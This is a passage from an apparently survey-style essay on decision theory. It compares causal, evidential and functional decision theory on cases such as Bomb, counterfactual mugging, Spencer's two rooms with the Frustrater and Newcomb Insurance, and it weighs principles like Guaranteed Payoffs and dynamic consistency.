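Her best choice then depends on whom she cares about. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and nothing she chooses will help her if she is simulated. If she cares just as much about the real agent, choosing Left in the simulation would save that agent $100. If D is $10 million, a follower of CDT who cares equally about both should take Left only if the chance that she is real is below about one in 100,000.

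But that chance depends on which box she is disposed to take. If it is Left, the real agent sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. If it is Right, the real agent almost always sees a bomb, so she is about as likely to be real as simulated and should take Right. Taking Left is therefore not clearly wrong under CDT in this version.

The commenter thinks updateless decision theory goes wrong for an agent who cares only about herself. The theory ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't include the information that a particular person in it is *me*. The commenter thinks this matters for people, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not for AIs, because engineers have no reason to make them selfish in this way. Someone else replied that, before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind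 herself to taking Left. The commenter answered that she could still say she never bound herself.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that the agent can't be the simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and the agent knows that she is. According to a reply on LessWrong, if she can tell the difference and this influences her decision, the simulation is a poor guide to what she will do.

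Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) repairs the case. In his version, *Bomb\**, the boxes are transparent, and the predictor predicted what the agent would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in Left. The error rate applies to that prediction. Schmied leaves out the simulation, which he considers unnecessary, so the predictor may have used something else, such as a lifetime of records. The right-hand box, instead of costing $100, now holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up.

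The earlier table still applies, with hours of cleaning in place of the $100. The agent can see the bomb and knows what each box will do, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should take Right, but the best policy is still to take Left. We can stipulate that this predictor's model of her is not conscious. One could insist that any model accurate enough to predict her must be conscious, but that is a claim about minds.

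Schmied notes that a real person who encountered something so unlikely should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad. Suppose she had at first allowed for some chance that the predictor was a fraud who planted bombs half the time, regardless of what people would choose. With D at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if that chance was below about one in 50,000. Few of us would trust a stranger's claims that much, so in a realistic version both sides would probably take Right. They disagree about Bomb\* only because the agent is sure of the predictor's record. Ordinary distrust may be part of why taking Left seems insane.

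### What the principle assumes

In comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski questions the principle. An agent who was certain of everything would be certain of her own act, and would have nothing to decide. MacAskill's wording avoids this problem, because it requires her to know only the state of the world and the outcome of each act. But in Bomb the state includes a forecast of her act. If the predictor never made mistakes, an agent who knew the forecast was Right would know that she would take Right, and she could not take Left.

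Demski concludes that in a case like Bomb, either the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, which brings in the earlier probabilities that a policy rule uses, or the agent has to evaluate an act that she couldn't possibly perform. MacAskill chose a predictor that sometimes makes mistakes. His agent can be certain that there is a bomb in the box without being certain what she will do about it, so this objection doesn't defeat the principle.

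Demski's other objection concerns the phrase "maximises utility". A follower of FDT could say that it is CDT and EDT that fail to maximise utility in Bomb, since their followers do worse by the odds that held before the forecast. MacAskill plainly means the utility each act would bring from now on, and FDT does violate the principle on that reading. But the two sides disagree about whether a rational agent maximises utility from her present standpoint or an earlier one. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore gives a reason to reject FDT only to someone who already finds the principle obvious.

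MacAskill's version of the principle for near-certainty might go like this. An agent who gives state S a probability of 1 − δ should choose act A over act B if A's advantage in S, multiplied by 1 − δ, is greater than B's greatest possible advantage in any other state, multiplied by δ. In Bomb, δ is the chance that the left-hand box is empty. Taking Left saves her $100 if the box is empty and costs her nearly $10 million if it isn't. She should therefore take Right unless she is more than 99.999% sure that there is no bomb, so MacAskill's case hardly depends on certainty.

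The near-certainty version is less firm about the hitchhiker. Suppose she thinks she may still be in the desert, imagining the city while the driver watches how she responds. If she is, paying would gain her about $1,000,000, so the principle stops forbidding it once she puts the probability of still being in the desert above about one in a thousand.

A defender of FDT might accept Guaranteed Payoffs only for cases in which nobody has forecast the agent's choice. If she can have either $5 or $10 and nobody's earlier act depended on which she would take, she should take the $10 under every rule. FDT satisfies the principle in this limited form, so the principle no longer counts against FDT.

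MacAskill has a good reason to resist the limit. The agent should take the $10 because she can see that it is more than $5, and in Bomb she can see just as clearly what each box will do to her. Defenders of FDT reply that ordinary cases can't show that this is why she should take the $10, because in those cases the act that has the best outcome from now on is also part of the best policy.

### The driver and the bomb

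Without the limit, the principle also rules out paying the driver. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can still think FDT is wrong about Bomb, but needs a reason other than its violation of Guaranteed Payoffs.

MacAskill accepts that she should refuse, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* Schwarz takes the corresponding view of the transparent boxes. Neither is inconsistent, but obeying the principle costs far more in some cases than in others. Someone who would obey it in Bomb pays about $100 that she could have saved, whereas someone in the desert who would obey it in the city can expect to lose $979,010 more than someone who would pay.

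Bentham's Bulldog offers another case against FDT. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each person. The predictor wakes only those who, thirty years later, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. Waking up is very good for them. After thirty years awake, a follower of FDT cuts off her leg, though this cannot change whether she was woken.

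The agent here is in the hitchhiker's position, even though the case sounds as bad as Bomb. She has had thirty good years because of her willingness to cut off her leg, and refusing now is like refusing to pay the driver. The agent in Bomb has received nothing for her willingness to take Left, because the predictor was wrong about her. A correct prediction would have saved her $100.

Gauthier's test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, captures this difference. Suppose the agent in Bomb had resolved to take Left. If she keeps the resolution, she dies, whereas without it she would have expected to lose only $100. By the test, she should drop the resolution and take Right, but the hitchhiker should still pay.

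The test thus gives the answers that many people may want in both cases. In Bomb, however, its followers pay the $100 almost every time, just as followers of CDT do, because the predictor knows that they would take Right on seeing a bomb and so nearly always plants one. The test also requires the woman who woke up to cut off her leg, since she would otherwise still be asleep. Anyone who finds that as absurd as taking the bomb needs another way to distinguish Bomb from the hitchhiker.

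### A lost bet

Defenders of FDT often compare the agent in Bomb to someone who took a good risk and was unlucky. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski compares the objection to a gambler complaining, after losing, that the bet no longer looks rational.

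Both comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. Passengers can't get off a falling plane, and a gambler has usually handed over her stake before she loses. A closer comparison would be a bet that the loser can refuse to pay.

Suppose a predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin toss. If she loses, she can pay $1 or back out. If she wins, she can ask for $2, but the predictor gives it to her only if he predicted that she would pay if she lost. He has no other influence on her life, and her utilities already include any guilt she would feel about backing out.

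If his forecasts are always right, someone who would pay after losing the toss gets ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 50 cents on average for each dollar staked, while someone who would back out gets nothing, whether she wins or loses. An agent who has lost the toss is certain that paying will cost her a dollar and backing out nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out, but a follower of FDT pays.

This example supports FDT better than anything its defenders can say about Bomb. Nobody dies, and losing is as likely as winning, so we can't attribute our intuitions to an extremely unlikely event. The bet is plainly worth having, yet people who obey Guaranteed Payoffs can't get it on these terms. The predictor can also be imperfect. If he is right with probability q, being someone who pays is worth q − 0.5 and being someone who backs out is worth 1 − q, so paying is the better policy whenever q is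 above 0.75.

A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can offer to hand over the dollar before the toss. She doesn't yet know how the coin will land, and a dollar staked on these terms is worth 50 cents to her, so the principle allows it. Bookmakers who take stakes in advance avoid the problem the same way. She could add that we probably think a loser should pay because she agreed to the bet, and that this agreement is hard to forget even when we stipulate that the payoffs include it.

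*Counterfactual mugging* removes both the agreement and the chance to pay in advance. A reliable predictor the agent has never heard of tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay on tails.

A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so she should pay under a policy rule but refuse under Guaranteed Payoffs.

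Unlike the hitchhiker, who is alive because she is someone who pays, the loser of the bet and the woman whom the predictor asks for $100 have received no benefit. They would have received money only if the coin had landed the other way. Before the toss, being someone who would pay gave each of them a valuable chance of winning, but that chance is now worth nothing. Here is how the cases compare, in dollars.

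| Case | Keep to the policy | Depart from it now | Expected without it | Guaranteed Payoffs | Gauthier's test | Policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | −1,000 | 0 | −990,000 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Lost bet | −1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | −100 | 0 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Bomb | Death | −100 | −100 | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |

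Gauthier's test excuses the loser from paying, because she would be better off if she had never made the bet. The test usually does not excuse her if she adopts a policy of making a hundred such bets, because she can then expect to win $50 overall, and paying a lost bet will usually leave her ahead of where she would have been without the policy. But no series of small savings could make up for her death, so a follower of the test would still refuse to take the bomb.

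Someone who thinks the loser of a single bet should pay can't appeal to Gauthier's test, and has a harder time rejecting Left in Bomb. In both cases the agent had a chance worth having, lost, and can still back out. The loss in Bomb is larger and less likely, but a policy rule already takes both differences into account.

Schmied mentions a version of counterfactual mugging with a "deterministic coin", whose other side could never have come up. The predictor might use a remote digit of π and ask for $100 if it is odd. An agent who has calculated the digit knows she could never have won. Unless she evaluates policies as if she hadn't yet done the arithmetic, a policy rule won't tell her to pay. Schmied thinks that global CDT and some versions of FDT fail in this case, but it is far from obvious that refusing to pay is a failure.

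### Replies and counter-replies

Demski holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and in Bomb that history affects what FDT recommends. Suppose someone plants a bomb in every left-hand box, whatever he expects people to do, and charges $100 for the right-hand one. The agent has the same options as in Bomb, and followers of CDT and EDT still take Right. A follower of FDT now takes Right too, because no policy would have kept the bomb out of the box. She takes Left only if the bomb is there because of a forecast about her.

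MacAskill finds this a strange thing to care about, since the bomb will kill her either way. Demski thinks MacAskill has described the problem from the standpoint of an agent who has already learned the unlucky result. The description of Bomb implies that other results were possible, and Demski evaluates her policy by all of them. He compares this to a one-player game drawn as a tree. Updateless decision theory picks the best plan for the whole tree and drops the usual requirement that the plan also be best from every later node. Guaranteed Payoffs is that requirement applied to nodes where the player knows exactly what each move will bring.

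In a discussion under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter says we don't have to assume the scene in Bomb is real. A policy says what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that the policy itself prevents. So when we ask what she would do on seeing the bomb, we may be asking about a situation that exists only in the predictor's calculations. Another commenter replies that if something is happening to her, it is real by definition.

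The first commenter's point works best when the predictor is perfect, because someone who would take Left would then never see a bomb. If the predictor has an error rate of one in 10²⁴, she might see one. The commenter treats such improbable events as not really happening, but MacAskill is asking what she should do if one does.

The argument over Bomb revived in the summer of 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog defended MacAskill's objection. Followers of FDT complain that it is unfair to say they burn "for no benefit", because the benefit comes from being disposed to take Left. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the description is accurate, since the agent knows when she acts that taking Left will bring her nothing good. Being disposed to take Left may be better, but on this view that is a separate question, because a decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not about which dispositions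 to have or how to program an AI.

One reader called this defining your way to victory. The complaint has some force, because defenders of FDT deny that the two questions have separate answers, and a definition can't prove those defenders wrong. But the complaint also applies to an argument that assumes there is no difference between a rational act and an act that comes from a beneficial disposition.

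Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT doesn't always make people richer. For example, a predictor might offer a box and put a million dollars in it only if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that we can always invent a mirror image, in which the predictor rewards people who would take only one box. If we give each problem and its mirror image equal weight, they cancel out. We should therefore compare rules on problems that are fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense and in which the agent knows how the situation works, including which simulations of her there might be. FDT does well on many of these, including the hitchhiker.

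The reply works against the invented predictor, but it doesn't resolve Bomb\*, where the agent knows how the situation works and the predictor cares only about which box she would take. FDT wins there too if results are averaged over everyone who faces the predictor, but MacAskill objects to judging her choice by that average. One commenter on the reply says that every theory is best by its own definition of expected utility, and suggests that CDT is about which act is rational in a particular situation, while FDT is about which decision procedure is rational across all situations.

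According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), critics judge the agent's situation, defenders judge her policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right. The paper treats the predictor in Bomb as another player, like a criminal who encrypts a company's files, and explains the predictor's note on that basis. A predictor who forecasts only what will actually happen couldn't leave an informative note, so this one has to work out what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

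### A theory of commitment

Schmied proposes that defenders of FDT stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice. Both sides accept that an agent who can precommit to refusing blackmail before anyone has predicted her behavior should do so. She can't foresee every situation of this kind, so he suggests that she make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the *great commitment* and the study of what it covers *commitment theory*. Commitment theorists would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational, leaving decision theorists to study which choices are rational.

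Schmied claims that this leads to the same acts as FDT. An agent who has made the commitment pays the driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes Left, the box with the bomb. She takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and doesn't have to believe that she can change the past or that burning to death is rational.

Guaranteed Payoffs can remain true on this proposal. Making the commitment may well be the agent's best option at the time, as being tied up was for Ulysses, and on Schmied's framing, carrying it out can still be irrational. This is close to Parfit's rational irrationality and to MacAskill's global CDT. Schmied prefers his own version because it expresses a single idea, and because he thinks dispositions formed in advance will fail in situations nobody anticipated. Someone who has made the great commitment can work out on the spot what she would have bound herself to do.

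Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good, but it can't influence a forecast someone has already made, as with the driver who judges by an old photograph. The predictor in Bomb\* is long dead, and may have made her forecast before the agent had thought about any of this. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been modelling us closely enough to tell the great commitment from FDT. That is reasonable for ordinary life, but not for his own example.

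It is also unclear whether anyone could keep the commitment. Schmied compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning. He accepts that only experience could show whether the commitment would hold when someone's life is at stake. In his story, the agent reaches for the safe box but stops because she would hate herself for taking it. If she would hate herself so much that living would be worse than burning, taking Left has the higher utility and doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. If she cannot take the safe box, she has no choice to make and the principle doesn't apply. She violates it only if she could take the safe box, would be better off taking it, and takes Left anyway.

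Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that Schmied concedes too much. Dai argued that the word "rational" matters because it is about what we should do. He didn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational before anyone had ruled out the simpler view that we should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested that one could speak of two facets of rationality instead. Dai replied that he cared more about getting the concept right than about winning people over, and worried that a convenient compromise would cause confusion later.

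Schmied doesn't think the proposal is the whole truth either. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he treats commitment theory as the starting point for discussion, then defends the metaphysical claims he thinks the full version of FDT needs.

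## The two rooms: forgoing a sum one could have had for certain

In Bomb\*, a follower of CDT obeys Guaranteed Payoffs by taking the safe box, and survives. But an agent can obey that principle at every choice and still end up with less than she could have had for certain. In 2019, the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published the problem that shows this most clearly.

An envelope holds $40, and two closed boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, forecast which one she would take. If he forecast A, he put the whole $100 in B, and if he forecast B, he put it in A. If he forecast the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The agent knows all this.

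A follower of CDT never takes the envelope. Let a be her probability that A holds the $100, b her probability that B does, and e her probability that each holds $50. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes, so she values taking A at 100a + 50e dollars and taking B at 100b + 50e dollars. These values add up to $100 whatever she believes, so at least one box is worth $50 or more to her, while the envelope is worth $40.

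As a follower of CDT leans towards A, she becomes more confident that A is empty, so B looks better, and the reverse happens if she then leans towards B. The envelope never looks best to her, and the box she finally takes is almost certainly empty. A follower of EDT takes the $40 envelope, because taking a box is strong evidence that it is empty. A follower of FDT also takes the envelope, because the Frustrater's forecast depends on her decision procedure. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply here, because the agent doesn't know what is in the boxes.

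### Thirty-five dollars or forty

*An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) adds a choice before this one. The agent must enter one of two rooms. She gets $35 if she enters Room 1, while in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater, who predicted yesterday what she would take if she went in.

Suppose she follows CDT and knows that she always will. At the door, she knows that she will take A or B if she enters Room 2. If the $100 is in A, the Frustrater must have forecast B, so she will almost certainly take B and get nothing. The same reasoning applies if the $100 is in B. Entering Room 2 is therefore worth close to nothing to her, so she chooses Room 1.

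The Frustrater doesn't have to be nearly perfect. In a milder example of Spencer's, the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the $100 is in A, a 40% chance that it is in B and a 20% chance that it is split evenly between them. If one box holds all the money, she thinks she has a 20% chance of picking it. Room 2 is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26, which is still less than 35.

She therefore accepts $35, although she knows the other room has an envelope with $40 and nobody would stop her taking it. If Room 2 were the only room and the Frustrater were almost always right, she would pay nearly $40 beforehand to have someone carry the boxes out.

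### Spencer's principle

Spencer says that a decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows of a particular option in it that would bring her that sum, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option in it would. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35. His *Guaranteed Principle* is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees one sum to a decision that forces a smaller one. He assumes for simplicity that she cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and knows she won't forget anything or change what she wants.

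Spencer's principle covers a choice that determines which options the agent will have later, whereas MacAskill's similarly named Guaranteed Payoffs concerns a single choice under certainty. Spencer's principle applies even if the agent has no idea what most of those later options would bring. A follower of CDT who takes the $35 breaks Spencer's principle but not MacAskill's. If the Frustrater never made mistakes, the CDT follower would be certain to leave Room 2 with nothing, so taking the $35 would be better.

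Spencer argues for the principle by first supposing that Room 2 holds only the envelope, in which case anyone would prefer it to Room 1. Adding the two boxes gives the agent more options. A rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options, so for her Room 2 with the boxes is at least as good as Room 2 without them, and therefore better than Room 1.

Several agents in earlier cases were glad to lose an option. The hitchhiker, for example, would pay to lose the option of refusing, but only because the driver may leave her behind if she has it. In the envelope case, the envelope contains $40 whatever the Frustrater forecasts, so the extra options can harm the agent only if she chooses one of them.

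That is why Spencer restricts the principle to agents who expect to choose rationally. He imagines having a brain lesion that makes him pick one of the worst options whenever he faces a certain kind of decision. He should then avoid such decisions, even when one of the options is good. By the same reasoning, he doesn't blame the follower of CDT for staying out of Room 2, since she would probably leave it with nothing. He thinks her mistake is that she is disposed to take a box once she is inside. If CDT were true, perfectly rational agents would follow it and know that they did, so they would have to protect themselves from their own choices. Spencer thinks rational agents never need to do that, so he concludes that CDT is false.

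A causal theorist could deny this last step by saying that the Frustrater penalises rational people, and that someone who expects to be penalised for choosing rationally has a good reason to avoid the choice. But the Frustrater offers $40 to anyone who wants it, so this defence needs an independent reason to think that turning it down is rational, and the only reason available is CDT's original calculation.

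### Replies on behalf of CDT

One reply is that the agent at the door has more than two options. Perhaps she can choose now to enter Room 2 and take A. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, CDT's formula values this option at $50. Taking B is also worth $50, and taking the envelope is worth $40. All three options are worth more than $35, so she would go in.

Spencer answers that she has no such options, because at the door she can only choose a room. Most causal theorists can't easily disagree, since they usually insist that an agent controls only her present act. Having them would not help her much anyway, because she would go into Room 2, take one of the boxes and almost certainly find it empty, which is worse than having $35.

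Oddly, on these figures CDT also values every way of entering Room 2 above Room 1, yet values entering Room 2 below Room 1. When she values "enter and take A", she holds the contents of the boxes fixed and supposes that she takes A whatever they are. When she values "enter", she considers which box she would in fact take, knowing that it would probably be the empty one. So she takes account of the link between her choice and the Frustrater's forecast before she has to choose, but ignores it when she chooses.

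Another reply changes how CDT calculates what would happen if she entered. Some versions use *imaging*, which moves the probability of each possibility in which she stays out to the most similar possibilities in which she enters. Suppose half of this probability moves to taking A and half to taking B, wherever the money is. If she is sure that she will stay out, entering is worth 50 to her, and this value falls towards 0 as she becomes more confident that she will enter. With a nearly perfect Frustrater, she values the two rooms equally when she thinks there is about a 30% chance that she will enter. Spencer points out that an agent who settles at that probability violates his principle, which requires her to prefer Room 2.

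Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, thinks the appeal of the envelope comes from risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent can give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater forecast the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100. It is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope.

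Solomon says that causal theorists can either adopt such a theory or dismiss the wish to take the envelope as another case of irrational caution. He also argues that the two-room version adds no further problem, but he grants that a risk-averse version of CDT only sometimes allows her to take the envelope. In his example, once she is more than about 77% sure that the Frustrater forecast the envelope, the boxes look better again, and if the Frustrater is reliable, she becomes surer of this as she settles on taking the envelope. The theory also violates the independence axiom that Hammond defended, and it does not help followers of CDT who are not averse to risk.

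### Plans to choose and plans to carry out

The two-room case is one of a family of cases in which CDT ranks a whole plan one way and its steps another, although nothing unexpected happens to the agent in between. Arif Ahmed's *Newcomb Insurance*, as retold in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty and the closed one holds either $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

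| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong pays more than taking one box and betting that it was right. Taking one box and betting that the forecast was wrong also always pays more than taking both and betting that it was right. Every plan that includes betting that the forecast was right is therefore worse than some other plan. But when the agent comes to bet, she knows which boxes she took and is confident that the predictor foresaw it, so she bets that the forecast was right. She has learned only what she chose, which she could have predicted at the start.

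Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the conflict to the way CDT treats evidence. Under CDT, an agent evaluating an act should ignore what it indicates about things it doesn't cause, but once she has performed it, she should use that same evidence to decide what to do next. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which they can disregard connections that any observer would see.

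Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021) distinguishes two ways a plan can be rational. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational to pick it from among whole plans. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each point, it would be rational to do what the plan prescribes there. One might expect every choosable plan to be implementable, at least for an agent with stable desires who receives no new information.

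He gives a counterexample by letting the agent in Newcomb Insurance toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. On Schwarz's favoured version of CDT, she may choose an option only if it still looks best when she is confident that she will choose it. If several options pass this test, she must take the one that looks most valuable when she is confident that she will choose it.

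If she chooses among whole plans, the only one she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. She can't settle on taking one box, because she would then be confident that it held $100, and taking both while betting against the forecast would look better. She can't settle on taking both either, because she would then expect an empty box. If she faces the choices one at a time, she knows that she will later bet on the predictor's accuracy, so she can settle on taking one box and ends up with $125.

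She therefore does better without the power to fix both choices at once, unlike the hitchhiker, who would pay a great deal for it. Schwarz explains that an agent who controls both choices gets more out of whatever the predictor has arranged, but that the predictor probably arranged something worse for her. He doesn't regard the conflict as a defect in CDT. He thinks her later act is like another person's, because she can't control it now, and he doesn't fault two people in a prisoner's dilemma because each would have done better if both had chosen differently. A more permissive version of CDT, which lets her choose any option that passes the test, avoids this counterexample. Schwarz proves that for this version, given a few assumptions about how the agent foresees her own choices, choosable plans are implementable in all but some bizarre situations.

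In a comment under the post, Dmitri Gallow describes a case that is harder to excuse. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C. She can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor predicts which box she will end up with. He puts nothing in that box, $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it.

Before she starts, planning to switch makes no sense, because choosing A and exchanging it for B is the same as choosing B at the outset, except that it costs $60. But suppose she is holding A and thinks she will keep it with probability x. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and switching is worth 100x − 60, so switching is better by 40 whatever x is. She therefore pays $60 and, if the predictor was right, gets an empty box that she could have had for nothing.

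Schwarz replied that on his view she should start out undecided, since no plan passes his test. If the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision, all three forecasts are equally likely, and she should keep her box. If he can foresee it, Schwarz agreed that she has to switch and called the case worrying.

### Is a sure loss irrational?

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two further situations in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). In the first, a follower of CDT makes a single choice that loses her money on average. The second extends this into a series of choices that loses her money for certain.

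Spencer doesn't think that such losses refute CDT. He discusses a variant of Ahmed's case in which the open box holds $10 and the closed one holds $50, or a debt of $50 if the predictor forecast that she would take both. The bets are the same as before. She is certain to gain $25 if she takes one box and bets that the forecast was wrong, and certain to lose $15 if she takes both and bets that it was right.

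Suppose she at first thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and knows that she will later bet on the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is then worth ½ × 75 − ½ × 125 = −25 and taking both is worth −15, so she takes both and loses $15 for certain. Spencer compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each chooses sensibly given its own beliefs, but together they lose money. The earlier self expects to do better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows, and the later self expects to do better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes she took.

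This excuse does not apply to the two rooms, because there the earlier and later selves agree that every course through Room 2 is worth more than $35. Schwarz's point about control explains why the agent at the door can't count on taking the envelope, but it doesn't answer Spencer's complaint, which is about what she would do inside Room 2, where taking the envelope is entirely up to her.

### How to value a plan

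Whether a rule is dynamically consistent depends partly on how it values a plan. In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) examine this for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, on which EDT rests.

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is how good it would be to learn that it is true. One can therefore treat a plan as the proposition that one of the outcomes it allows will occur. With the two transparent boxes, the plan to leave the small box whatever she sees is worth far more than the plan to take both. But once she knows whether the large box is full or empty, she would rather have the extra $1,000 either way, so she abandons the better plan.

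Huttegger and Rothfus avoid such reversals by treating a plan as a set of conditionals, such as "if the large box is full, I take both". The agent values each conditional by supposing that its condition is in fact true. They argue that followers of EDT are dynamically consistent when they value plans this way. But a follower of EDT still takes both boxes when she sees that the large one is full, so to be consistent she must have planned to do so from the start. The predictor then almost always leaves the large box empty, so she is no richer even though she no longer changes her mind.

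In his dissertation *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus (2020) proposes a condition for followers of CDT that he calls *Autonomy*, which requires a rational agent to regard her acts as evidence only about what they cause. He proves that followers of CDT who satisfy it are dynamically consistent, and gives a method for turning violations of it into inconsistencies. An agent who satisfied Autonomy would not regard taking A as a sign that A is empty, so she would consider Room 2 worth at least 50 and go in.

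CDT and EDT then recommend the same acts, but only because Autonomy implies that a fully rational agent cannot believe what these problems say she believes. That is hard to accept if she has watched the Frustrater correctly predict hundreds of people's choices. Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that philosophers discussing Newcomb's problem often assume, contrary to Autonomy, that someone who takes one box can be confident that the predictor foresaw it.

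According to the abstract of Rothfus's *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), if agents can have the beliefs that make CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, then every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent in a similar way. Dynamic inconsistency is then an objection to CDT in particular only if the theory held by CDT's critics rejects one of those postulates.

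### Five principles in conflict

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* lists five plausible principles and uses the two rooms to argue that dominance under certainty, which is close to Guaranteed Payoffs, is the one to give up.

- Statewise dominance: suppose exactly one of several facts is true, and the agent's choice can't affect which. If learning any of them would leave her thinking B at least as good as A, and learning some of them would make her prefer B, then she should prefer B now.
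- Spencer's principle.
- Dominance under certainty: if A is certain to bring one outcome and B is certain to bring a better one, she should prefer B.
- Transitivity: if she prefers B to A and C to B, she should prefer C to A.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Statewise dominance is plausible only for acts that leave the agent no later choice, a limit the essay doesn't state. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and the agent can either take $60 or enter a room where she wins $100 for guessing how it landed. She would enter if she learned the result, whether heads or tails, but without knowing it she should take the $60.

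With that limit, the derivation uses four outcomes: $0, $35, $40 and $100. Suppose that if the Frustrater forecasts that she will take the envelope, he tosses a coin to choose which box gets the $100. He makes his forecast after she enters Room 2.

1. If two acts each bring either $100 or nothing, the one with the greater chance of $100 is better.
2. One of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding the $100, so it is at least as good as an even gamble between $100 and nothing. She prefers that gamble to $40, so by transitivity she prefers the box to the envelope.
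3. If she enters Room 2, she therefore takes a box, and she gets the $100 only if the Frustrater has made a mistake.
4. By continuity, some chance of winning $100 is exactly as good to her as $35. If she values dollars equally, it is 35%.
5. If the Frustrater makes mistakes less often than that, she prefers Room 1.
6. Room 1 forces $35 and Room 2 guarantees $40, so she violates Spencer's principle.

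The essay derives step 1 from statewise dominance alone, but the step also requires dominance under certainty, so that the agent prefers the $100 in states where one act pays $100 and the other pays nothing. Steps 4 and 5 swap the best and worst outcomes, so the essay treats a smaller chance of the worst outcome as a reason to stay out. Swapping them back repairs the argument. Step 3 also assumes that the agent can foresee her own choice, as Spencer's argument does.

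The five principles therefore can't all be true. The essay concludes that at most three can be, but its proof allows four. EDT satisfies four and violates statewise dominance. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, someone who follows EDT takes one box, although she would take both if she learned what the closed box held, whatever that was. She satisfies Spencer's principle because once inside a room she never picks an option that looks worse to her than the guaranteed sum, and she values entering the room at the average of what she expects her choices there to bring. CDT also satisfies four, but it violates Spencer's principle.

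FDT has to give up Spencer's principle as well as dominance under certainty, although according to the essay it gives up only the latter. Anything that forces a sum also guarantees it, so Spencer's principle already includes dominance under certainty. For example, someone might see $1,000,000 in the large transparent box. Taking both boxes guarantees $1,001,000 and leaving the small one forces $1,000,000, so under Spencer's principle she should take both, but a follower of FDT refuses. The same is true if taking both leads to a further choice, such as whether to carry the money in a red bag or a blue one.

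FDT doesn't always satisfy statewise dominance either. Suppose the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem considered only what the agent would do without looking inside the closed box. A follower of FDT would take one box if she hadn't looked, but if she looked by accident she would take both, whatever she saw, because the prediction didn't depend on what she would do after looking.

| Principle | EDT | CDT | FDT |
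|---|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | Gives up | Keeps | Gives up in some problems |
| Spencer's principle | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up |
| Dominance under certainty | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

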